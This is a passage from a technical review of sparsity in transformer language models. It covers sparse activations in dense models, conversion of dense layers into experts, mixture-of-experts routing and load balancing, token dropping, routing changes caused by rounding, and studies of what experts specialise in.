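Developers can also train a model to activate fewer units per token. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, put a rectifier on the gate and added a penalty proportional to the average size of the activations. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 units per layer. Without the penalty, an average token activated 911 of them (16%). With a mild penalty, it activated fewer than 30 (about 0.5%), and mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary model.

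Performance began to decline only below that level. The larger models in the study also needed fewer units, 24 per layer at 2 billion parameters compared with 39 at half a billion. All of the models are small by current standards.

A thirtyfold cut in active units with almost no loss in performance suggests that the number of units active in an ordinary model is a poor guide to how many its task requires. Li and colleagues had seen something similar when they capped a vision transformer at 128 active units out of 3,072 per layer. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 74.8%. When they trained on data with 80% of the labels randomised, the capped model was more accurate than the uncapped one, at 31% against 25%.

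The number of active units varies widely from token to token. In the penalised 1.5-billion-parameter model, the busiest token in a layer often activated more than ten times as many units as the average token. Cetin and colleagues found that pieces of web addresses such as "nih" and "gov" used the fewest units, along with fragments like "doesn", after which the next token is easy to guess. "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among the tokens that used the most. Activity was also much higher at the very beginning of a text and fell steeply after the first few tokens.

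Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its computation on tokens that carry a lot of information or lack earlier context. That fits both patterns. The penalty may also contribute to them, because it discourages units from being active unless they improve the prediction.

Findings on how activity varies with depth are less consistent. In the penalised model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first few and last few layers of T5 and the vision transformer were denser than the middle layers. In LLaDA, the early and late layers tolerated the most deletion. These studies differ in architecture, training and measure, and together give no reason to expect the same pattern across layers in all transformers.

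### Do the same units come back?

A model that uses few of its units on each token could use the same units on every token or different ones. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 ReLU units per layer. They counted the units that were active on a single token, on at least one token in a 512-token text, and on at least one token in a batch of 16 such texts.

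In the last layer, an average token activated 3.0% of the units, a text activated 58.0%, and the batch activated 95.6%. In the first layer, the figures were 4.1%, 12.2% and 13.3%. The two layers are almost equally sparse on a single token, but across the batch the first layer reuses a small set of units while the last uses nearly all of them. Among units that were active at least once in a text, the typical one was active on about 69 of the 512 tokens in the first layer and about 3 in the last.

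If each token activated a random 3.0% of the units in the last layer, 512 tokens would together activate practically all of them. They activated 58%, so tokens in the same text reuse units more than chance would predict. This isn't yet evidence that related texts share a sub-network, because the same thing would happen if some units were often active in any text.

Some of the sparsity came from units that were permanently unused. By step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of all units were off for an entire batch. Wild and Anderson held those units at zero for the rest of training and saw no statistical difference in accuracy. When they did the same to an equal share of units chosen at random, performance collapsed. Training had in effect pruned the unused units, regardless of the input. At the end of training, nearly half of the unused units were in the first layer, where 84% of units had gone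 from on to off since the start.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured overlap directly in LLaDA by dividing the number of units that two active sets share by the number in either. Two sets of 100 units with 60 in common would score 60/140, or 0.43. The overlap between neighbouring steps of the diffusion process stayed fairly steady, but except perhaps in the earliest layers, it was too low for a program to reuse one step's active set at the next. Overlap with the first step dropped quickly. Ordinary left-to-right models seem to differ, since earlier work that Szatkowski and colleagues cite found their active sets relatively stable once the prompt had ended.

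### Converting a dense model into experts

If units recur in groups, it should be possible to find the groups and run only the ones a token needs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, did this with T5 models that they had fine-tuned for particular tasks:

1. They ran the task's training data through the model and, for every pair of units in a layer, added up the product of their activations whenever both were on.
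2. They treated these totals as the strengths of links between units, and used a graph-partitioning program to divide the layer into groups of 32 with strong links inside each group. T5-Large, with 4,096 units per layer, got 128 groups, which serve as the experts.
3. For each layer they trained a small router, which takes the layer's input and predicts the total activation in each group.
4. For each token, they ran only the groups with the highest predictions.

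The conversion does not change the original weights, and running every group reproduces the original output exactly. With 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights in use, the converted models kept over 95% of their performance. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% on two of the three main tasks with 10% of its units in use, while the smallest needed 30% to 40% of its units to reach that level. Using a quarter of the weights doubled the speed on an ordinary processor, but the speedup on a graphics processor was only 1.2 times.

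Because BERT's units use a smooth activation function, Zhang and colleagues had to replace it with a rectifier and briefly retrain the model before converting it. The converted model recovered 97% of BERT's performance with 30% to 40% of its units.

The paper's subtitle, which states that feed-forward layers *are* mixtures of experts, looks too strong given the paper's own control experiment. Zhang and colleagues also divided the units of T5-Large into groups at random, and tried different ways of selecting 20% of the groups. The "ideal" selector below picks the groups with the largest total true activations. The "one member" selector scores a group by how well the token matches the incoming weights of a single unit drawn from it.

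| Groups | Selector | Sentiment | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact model | none | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| co-active | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| random | trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| co-active | trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| random | one member | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| co-active | one member | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

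Even when units are grouped at random, running a fifth of them comes within about two points of the intact model, provided the groups to run are chosen ideally. Because so few units are active on each token, any division leaves some groups more active than others, and running the more active groups preserves most of the output. The main result of the conversion is therefore evidence that the model uses few of its units on each token, but almost no evidence that the units form functional groups.

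The rows further down are better evidence. A trained router loses one to four points more with random groups than with co-active ones, so co-active groups are easier to predict from the input. The gap is widest when one unit represents the whole group. With random groups, accuracy on the last two tasks then falls almost to chance, because one unit's activity gives little information about the other 31. It gives a fair amount in a co-active group, so the members do tend to respond to the same tokens.

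This is evidence of recurrence, with two qualifications. Groups formed by weight similarity did much worse on the same check, at 70.6, 36.4 and 41.8. The co-activation counts also came from the same task as the test, so the groups may reflect that task more than any general division of labour.

Conversion does not test whether the groups are separable, because it always runs the selected groups together, with the attention layers intact, and scores the result on the task as a whole. Zhang and colleagues did not delete individual groups to see which abilities were lost. Their usage counts suggest that deleting a group might often cause broad damage. In the converted T5-Small, which ran 20% of its groups, some groups took part in more than 80% of cases and others in fewer than 10%. The inputs to the rarely used groups resembled one another, but those to the busiest groups did not, so the busiest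 groups seem to do general work that most inputs require.

Later conversions let the number of active experts vary by token. A 2024 method cited by Szatkowski and colleagues keeps every expert whose activation reaches a set fraction of the strongest, so an easy token can use fewer experts than a hard one.

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) examined how the use of a model's units varies between tasks. The term "emergent modularity" comes from earlier work on T5, which found that units with similar functions tend to be active together. The paper's method groups units into "experts" by the similarity of their incoming weights and uses each group's average weights as its router, so it needs no extra training. Across eight language tasks, the use of some experts depended on the task, alongside a shared core. One expert was highly active in all eight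 tasks. Another was highly active in two, one on duplicate questions and one on whether a sentence follows from another, but was barely active in two others.

Fine-tuning with only some of the groups active also gave slightly better models. BERT-Large's average score on the eight tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1, and Llama 2 7B's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 47.0% to 47.6%. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the improvement in BERT-Large depended on using only some groups at run time. When they merged the groups back into an ordinary dense layer after fine-tuning, the improvement remained. When they fine-tuned the model normally and split it into groups only at run time, there was no improvement on average. The improvement therefore came from leaving some groups inactive during fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that the finished model works better as a set of sub-networks.

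## How routers choose experts

Unlike dense models, mixture-of-experts (MoE) models explicitly select which parts run for each token. An MoE layer replaces a transformer's single feed-forward layer with several separate ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that selects a few experts for each token. The other experts do not run for that token, so there is no need to choose a threshold below which a part counts as off.

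### One token's route through a layer

Let h be a token's vector when it reaches a layer with N experts, of which k will run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, give the formulas for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba:

1. The router multiplies h by a learned vector rᵢ for each expert, which gives that expert's score: sᵢ = h · rᵢ
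2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T.
3. It turns the selected scores into positive weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with the sum running over T.
4. Each selected expert processes h, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), again over T.

The layer then adds y to the residual stream, as an ordinary feed-forward layer would.

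Here is a case with four experts and k = 2, for the token vector h = (1, 2):

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2.00 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.00 | none | not computed |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0.19, 0.4) | 0.99 | none | not computed |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Their weights are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27, so y = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54). The next MoE layer uses its own router to select from its own experts.

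Expert 4 missed selection by 0.01. If its score rose to 1.01, it would replace expert 3 at almost the same weight. If its output were (0, −2), the second number in y would then jump from 0.54 to −0.54. A rectified unit can't cause such a jump, because its output is zero at the point where it switches on. An expert that crosses the cutoff has a substantial weight as soon as it is selected, which makes MoE layers sensitive to tiny changes in the scores.

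The number of experts selected, k, varies between designs. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, by Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives 1 and 2 as the common choices, while Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts. Many designs also add random noise to the scores during training, so that the router selects experts it would otherwise skip.

### Training a hard choice

Like the open-or-shut gates of Bengio and colleagues, the selection in step 2 provides no usable gradient. MoE layers mostly get around this by training the weights in step 3 and letting the selection follow. In the worked case, the effect of expert 1's score on the output is

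∂y/∂s₁ = g₁g₃ (E₁(h) − E₃(h))

If moving the output from expert 3's towards expert 1's would reduce the error, gradient descent raises s₁. The router therefore learns by comparing the experts that ran, and it can't learn whether expert 2 or 4 would have done better because the layer never computed their outputs.

If k = 1 and the weights are computed from only the selected expert's score, that expert gets a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the router gets no gradient from the prediction error. A layer that runs one expert can avoid this by computing the weights over all N scores before selecting.

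The experts' own weights have a similar limitation. As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, write it, if expert e is not in T and θₑ stands for its weights, then

∂y/∂θₑ = 0

In each layer, an expert gets a direct training signal only from the tokens the router sends it. This lets experts specialise, but it also makes training unstable. An expert that starts out slightly better, perhaps by chance, gets more tokens, improves faster and gets higher scores from the router, which bring it still more tokens. This can end in *routing collapse*, where the router sends nearly everything to a few experts and the rest stay poorly trained. The vowel experiments of 1991 ended in much the same way, with only two or three experts in use.

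Collapse wastes the memory that holds the idle experts. It also slows computation, since developers usually spread the experts over many processors and a layer can't finish before its busiest expert does.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Load balancing is any training device that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. The standard one adds a penalty to the training error:

L = α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts are used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, and N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1. If k is 1 and every token goes to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.7, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The shares fᵢ are computed from counts and have no gradient, but the probabilities do, so the penalty pushes each expert's probability down in proportion to fᵢ. Cai and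 colleagues report that Mixtral, DBRX and DeepSeek-V2 use a penalty of this kind, typically with α = 0.01.

An earlier method from 2017, which Cai and colleagues also describe, balanced the total weight given to each expert. One expert could still receive a few tokens at high weight while another received many at low weight, so the method needed a second penalty to balance the number of tokens per expert.

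The penalty does not depend on which expert suits a token. If half of a batch is computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread that code across experts, even when one expert handles code best. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a small penalty weight α allowed routing to collapse and a large one made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

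Their alternative removes the penalty and gives each expert a bias bᵢ. The router selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias by a fixed 0.001 for every expert that received more than the average number of tokens, and raises it by the same amount for every expert that received fewer. Suppose expert 3 in the worked case is overloaded and expert 4 underused. The gap of 0.01 between their scores closes after five batches, and after the sixth the token goes to expert 4, even if the token's vector and the router's learned vectors haven't changed.

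Wang and colleagues compared this with a penalty of α = 0.001 in models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They measured imbalance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average.

| Model | Method | Excess load of busiest expert | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | penalty | 72% | 9.56 |
| 1 billion | bias | 4% | 9.50 |
| 3 billion | penalty | 52% | 7.97 |
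| 3 billion | bias | 4% | 7.92 |

Balance improves greatly, but prediction improves only slightly. Both methods move tokens between experts for reasons unrelated to the tokens' content. This matters for the sub-network question because the tokens an expert receives depend partly on the need to keep the hardware busy.

In expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, which balances the load perfectly. But whether an expert picks a token depends on the other available tokens, including later ones in the same text, which a language model is supposed to predict without seeing. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the assignments could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

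Shared experts address duplication instead of collapse. If every expert sees a bit of everything, each has to learn the same basics, such as common grammar. DeepSeek's MoE design therefore sets aside some experts that run for every token, and the router chooses only among the others:

y = Σ Eⱼ(h) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h) over the selected ones

Shared experts are an always-active core built into the architecture, like the one Jarvis et al. and Qiu et al. found in dense networks. Some models, such as Qwen3, have no shared experts.

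### Why the number of possible paths means little

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that Mistral AI released in 2023, runs two of eight experts for each token in each of its 32 layers. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight, so a token can take any of 28³² (about 2 × 10⁴⁶) paths through the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 × 10¹² combinations in a single layer.

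If each path counts as a sub-network, these models contain more sub-networks than any training run could use. A run of ten trillion tokens could use at most 10¹³ of Mixtral's paths, leaving almost all of them unused. The same problem arose with rectified networks, where nearly every image had its own activation pattern.

Designers can also raise the number of possible expert combinations by dividing the same weights into more experts, which does not by itself increase what the network can do. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models that divided the same number of weights into 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts and ran a quarter of them each time. The total and active sizes stayed the same, while the number of possible combinations per layer rose from 28 (two of 8) to about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ (sixteen of 64).

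The count also treats two paths as different if they differ by one expert in one layer, although they share nearly all their weights. The overlap between paths is more informative. Two random choices of k experts from N share k²/N experts on average, which is half an expert both for two from eight (4/8) and for 8 from 128 (64/128). If tokens with related content shared four or five of their eight experts while unrelated tokens shared about half of one, the router would be reusing subsets according to content. Designers guarantee sparse use when they set k and N, so the main question about a trained MoE model is whether the same subsets recur for related tokens. The answer depends on what each expert responds to.

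### Total and active parameters

Developers usually state two sizes for an MoE model, the total number of parameters and the number "active", or used, for each token. The figures for Mixtral come from *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024), and those for the two newer Mistral models come from Mistral AI's own pages, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Alibaba included rounded figures in the name Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active.

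| Model | Year | Total | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion | 10% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5% |

When Mistral released a test version of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, its documentation listed 49 billion active parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The page for the November release lists 52 billion.

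Active parameters include the parts that run for every token, chiefly the attention layers and the embeddings, which store a vector for each word or piece of a word. Mixtral's two sizes are enough to work out how large these parts are. If S is the size of everything that always runs and X is the size of one expert summed over all the layers, then

S + 8X = 46.7 and S + 2X = 12.9

Subtracting gives X ≈ 5.6 and S ≈ 1.6. About 1.6 billion parameters run for every token, and the router selects another 11.3 billion from a pool of 45 billion. The name "8x7B" misleadingly suggests eight models of 7 billion parameters each. The experts share one set of attention layers, and expert 3 in one layer has no special connection with expert 3 in the next. Every path through Mixtral uses the shared 1.6 billion parameters, so no two paths are entirely separate.

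The active count is also an upper limit on what a token needs, since Szatkowski and colleagues could delete many activations inside Qwen3's experts.

Each token uses only a few experts, but a server has to keep all of them in memory. *The qs Inequality* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per expert as Bk/E, where B is the number of tokens processed together, k the number of experts each token uses, and E the total number of experts. With 64 tokens and 8 of 128 experts per token, each expert gets four tokens on average. If the choices were random, about 98% of the experts would run for at least one token in the batch. An MoE model saves multiplications by running a small subset of experts for each token, but a page of text may use nearly all the experts in the layer.

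### Skipped layers, early exits and dropped tokens

Some networks choose among whole layers instead of experts. A router in front of a block decides whether a token goes through it or bypasses it on the residual stream:

h_next = h + m · Block(h)

Block(h) is what the block would add, and m is 1 or 0. A model with 32 such blocks has 2³² (about 4 billion) subsets of layers.

An early-exit network has extra classifiers at intermediate layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough, for example when its top answer has a probability above 90%. The subsets of layers used are nested. An easy input might use layers 1 to 8 and a hard one layers 1 to 32, so the hard input uses every layer the easy one does. Early exit saves computation, but it can't give unrelated inputs separate parts of the network, which the recurrence test requires.

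Other designs drop or merge tokens that carry little information. The remaining tokens all go through the same weights, so the input selects which data the network processes, while the sub-network stays the same.

### Routes that depend on other people's text

An MoE layer can also drop tokens as a side effect of load balancing. To stop a popular expert from holding up the hardware, many systems limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

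capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / N, rounded to a whole number

With 96 tokens, eight experts, k = 2 and a capacity factor C of 1.25, each expert can process at most 30 tokens. If 35 tokens select the same expert, five of them exceed its capacity. Some systems send these five to another expert. In other systems, the five tokens don't receive that expert's output, and a token that all its selected experts drop passes through the layer unchanged on the residual stream.

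A common rule fills each expert's places in batch order. A sentence near the end of the batch can then lose access to an expert because earlier text has filled it, and on a shared server that text may come from another user. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) calls order-based dropping unstable because shuffling a batch can change which tokens the layer drops. *OpenMoE* (2024) points out that the layer is more likely to drop tokens that come later in a long text. If a text begins with many line breaks and one expert handles line breaks, that expert may be full before the rest of the text reaches it.

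A higher limit reduces dropping but uses more computation and memory. *MegaBlocks* (2022) found that dropping tokens significantly reduced model quality, and cited earlier work in which some models needed a capacity factor as high as 11 to avoid dropping any. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), dropping increased quickly with the number of experts when there were only just enough places for every token. Mixtral's default version drops no tokens because it has no capacity limit.

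### Near-ties and rounding

Routes can change even without a capacity limit. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a program adds several numbers can slightly change the total. This order may differ between two programs that run the same model, or within one program when the batch size changes. The difference in the total is normally negligible, but if two experts are nearly tied at the cutoff, it can change which one runs.

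Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They were studying reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers and commonly uses two programs, an inference engine that writes the answers and a training engine that recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then passed the same text through the same weights in the training engine:

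- About 10% of routing decisions differed, counting one decision per token and layer.
- 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.
- The average token had a different choice in about six layers.

The effect on the output was much smaller. Ma and colleagues measured it by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence between the training and inference engines was 0.0015 for this MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When they made the training engine reuse the routing choices recorded by the inference engine, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so the routing differences caused most of the gap between the two models.

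These results count against treating a token's exact path as its sub-network. Nearly every token took a different path in the two engines, yet most predictions hardly changed. Jin and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If two experts produce the same output for a token, swapping them changes the path but not the answer. Some predictions did change a lot, however, and tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the engines were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

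Precision also affects the rate. In *FP8-RL* (2026), running the router with 8-bit numbers increased the mismatch between the two engines. Using 16-bit numbers brought it close to the normal level, and 32-bit numbers gave little further improvement. Routes also change during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that about 10% of tokens changed their top-ranked expert between the generation of an answer and the next training step, again in a model with 30 billion parameters. That figure doesn't count changes among the other seven experts selected for each token. The paper instead recommends measuring the overlap between the full sets, which is the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets. Replacing one expert of eight gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78.

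Reinforcement learning works less well because the update may train experts that had no part in producing the answer. Ma and colleagues tested a remedy, replaying the recorded choices during the update, which training software such as the system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) now includes. But the update then leaves out experts that the current router would have selected, and both Jin and colleagues and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warn that this can bias training. Jin and colleagues instead discard the answers whose routes changed most, by default 8% of all answers.

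Rounding also affects dense models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small dense model on single texts and then on batches of 32. The top-ranked next token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), always where the leading candidates were almost tied. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the answers of a dense model with 14 billion parameters and two MoE models changed depending on what else was in the batch. Its experiments did not record which experts ran, so they can't show that routing caused the changes.

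Rounding has a larger effect when it occurs throughout training. Xin trained a model with 25 million parameters and 16 experts several times from the same starting weights and data, changing only how the work was divided among processes. This changed the order of the additions, and so the rounding. The models were equally good at predicting text, but 92% of their routing decisions differed, and their predictions differed 80% as much as those of models with different random starting weights. For a dense model with the same number of active parameters, predictions differed 12% as much at 32-bit precision and 58% as much at 16-bit precision.

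The divergence began at near-ties. By step 16, the 10% of routing decisions with the smallest margins had changed 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. These changes sent gradients to different experts, and the differences then spread to decisions with wide margins. When Xin divided the same weights into 64 experts instead of 8, near-ties rose from 2.7% to 23.3% of decisions.

An expert identified in one training run may therefore have no exact counterpart in another. The result is less drastic than 92% suggests. A decision counted as different if even one of the four selected experts had changed, so the sets may still have overlapped a good deal. And when Xin changed the division of work 84% of the way through training instead of at the start, the final model was almost the same. These were very small models trained on only 20 million tokens, so the rates may not apply to large ones.

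## What experts specialise in

Researchers have variously argued that tokens reaching the same expert share a topic, a spelling, a grammatical role, or nothing that a person would recognise. Four of the studies below examined OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer, and they disagree about what its experts do. They disagree partly because "specialise" can refer to the tokens an expert receives or to what it does with them, and partly because the studies measure different things, from a whole expert's share of the routing down to single neurons inside it.

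### Topics or tokens

The earliest evidence comes from reports by developers, who ran text from different fields through their models and counted how often the router chose each expert. OLMoE's developers and DeepSeek both found that different fields used markedly different sets of experts, according to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026). Mistral AI saw no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral, as quoted in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral is an exception because of "sparse upcycling", in which developers start the experts as copies of a trained dense layer.

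*OpenMoE* reported that a token's identity largely determined its expert, regardless of the surrounding text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts per layer. They put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code. The first layer used mostly the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar result when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one.

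These are only illustrations, but the pattern is plausible because a router in the first layer receives little information beyond the token's identity, while a later one can respond to the context that attention has added. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the *OpenMoE* result to insufficient training.

Counting selections can also miss differences in what the experts contribute. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) switched off Mixtral's 256 experts in many combinations and scored the model on nine small tasks (three on arithmetic, five on recognising a language and one on naming capital cities). For each expert they estimated a Shapley value, the average change in the score when that expert joins a group of others, using a sample of 1,000 random joining orders.

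In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for every task. In the other 26 layers, an expert's contributions were similar only across tasks of the same kind. One expert in the first layer mattered for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

Mixtral's later experts therefore differ in which tasks they help with, even though its developers saw no pattern by topic. The two results are compatible because multiplying numbers and recognising Italian differ in the processing they require as well as in topic. Each task had at most 30 items, so the contributions of individual experts are uncertain.

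### The same few experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the most important experts do not specialise by subject at all. They used MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they sorted into nine broader domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. In each layer they looked for what they call a standing committee:

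1. They recorded the probabilities that the router gave to all the experts at the last token of each question.
2. They averaged these probabilities within each domain and ranked the experts by the result.
3. They kept the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number the model normally runs.
4. From these they selected the experts with the best combinations of a high average rank and a steady one.

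The resulting committees were small, and they received far more weight than an even division would give them. These are the ranges for an early, a middle and a late layer of each model:

| Model | Experts per layer | Committee members | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3–4 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3–5 | 51–67% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 2–3 | 30–44% |

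According to the paper's abstract, the committee receives most of the routing weight, but in OLMoE its share stays below half. The overlap between domains is still high in all three models. On average, the top-k sets of two domains had an overlap of 0.87, measured as the number of experts they share divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets combined. Two random sets of 8 experts from 64 would have an overlap of about 0.07.

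These figures are hard to reconcile with load balancing if they describe ordinary text. DeepSeek trained V2-Lite with a penalty on uneven use. If use were even, four of the 64 experts would handle about 6% of the load, but the committee in one late layer took 71%. The most likely explanation is that the figures describe a single position in the text. The last tokens of multiple-choice questions probably resemble one another whatever the subject, because the model is about to choose an answer in each case. Wang, Xu and colleagues add supplementary results from web text, but their main analysis uses only multiple-choice questions.

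Other experiments show that position and format strongly affect which experts a model uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The model used the same experts in the later layers while reading both texts, but the patterns diverged as it wrote its answer to the exam question. When the researchers kept only the 12 experts in the last two layers that a single handwritten paragraph had activated most, prediction error rose by less than 10% on other prompts but substantially on text that included the model's answers.

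They suspect that this collapse comes from the fixed phrases with which gpt-oss begins its reasoning, since ERNIE-4.5-21B, a model without such reasoning, showed no similar collapse. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect of format in six other models. The sets of neurons important for two samples of multiple-choice text overlapped by 67% on average, compared with only 35% for multiple-choice text and continuous text with the same content or in the same language.

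Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many other experts. Some shared experts are to be expected, because text on every subject uses grammar.

Committee membership also depended on the number of experts selected. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original committee's members remained in the new committee. Fewer than 30% remained when they raised it to 12 or 16.

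Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its committee. Masking the committee's experts in a single layer lowered the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late layer. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. But with the late-layer experts masked, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that masking disrupted the model's ability to produce a proper answer, whether or not it also affected reasoning or knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with masking random or equally active experts outside the committee.

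### Routing follows the hidden state

A token's vector at a given layer is also called its hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router scores each expert by multiplying this vector by a learned one. For two tokens i and j, the difference between their scores for expert e is

sₑ(i) − sₑ(j) = rₑ · (hᵢ − hⱼ)

If the two hidden states are close, this difference is small for every expert, so the tokens tend to use the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version:

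‖P(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + remainder

P is the matrix of all the router's vectors, and Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The remainder is small when these directions account for most of the variation, so the distance along them limits how much the scores can differ.

Tokens that use similar experts need not have similar hidden states. A router with 64 experts measures a hidden state of 2,048 numbers along at most 64 directions, so two tokens can differ along at least 1,984 other directions and still receive identical scores. In measurements on five models, similar hidden states always produced similar scores, but different ones sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but its data show that they are not necessary.

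Similar scores can still select different experts, because experts near the cutoff may be almost tied. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens had a different expert in sixth place.

The argument explains why developers saw different experts used for different fields. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, pairs with similar average hidden states also used similar experts, and two texts from the same collection generally had more similar hidden states than a web text and a mathematical text. So a router can send different topics to different experts without sorting by topic itself, provided that the rest of the network has already given those topics different vectors. This mechanism is compatible with almost any account of what the experts do, because what they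 specialise in still depends on what the hidden states represent.

### How load balancing affects what the router can use

Load balancing changes which parts of the hidden state the router responds to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified case in which every hidden state is the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

Here μ is the same for all tokens, and the individual parts ξᵢ average out to zero. The training program penalises any difference between the experts' average probabilities and an even share of 1/E, where E is the number of experts. If the scores are small, the average probability of expert e is approximately

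1/E + (rₑ · μ − average of r · μ over all experts)/E

The individual parts have disappeared from this average, so any imbalance comes from μ. If μ contributes 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 to the scores of four experts, their average probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The averages are equal only if μ adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the ranking of the experts nor their probabilities for any token. What the tokens have in common therefore has no effect on routing when the router is perfectly balanced.

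Real training also rewards good predictions, so the effect should be only partial. In gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty, hidden states within a text became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not. In those later layers, the router's vectors were less aligned with the shared direction, as the proof would suggest.

Trinity-Mini, a model trained without the penalty, showed no such suppression. This is limited evidence, because the model's hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. Its developers also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

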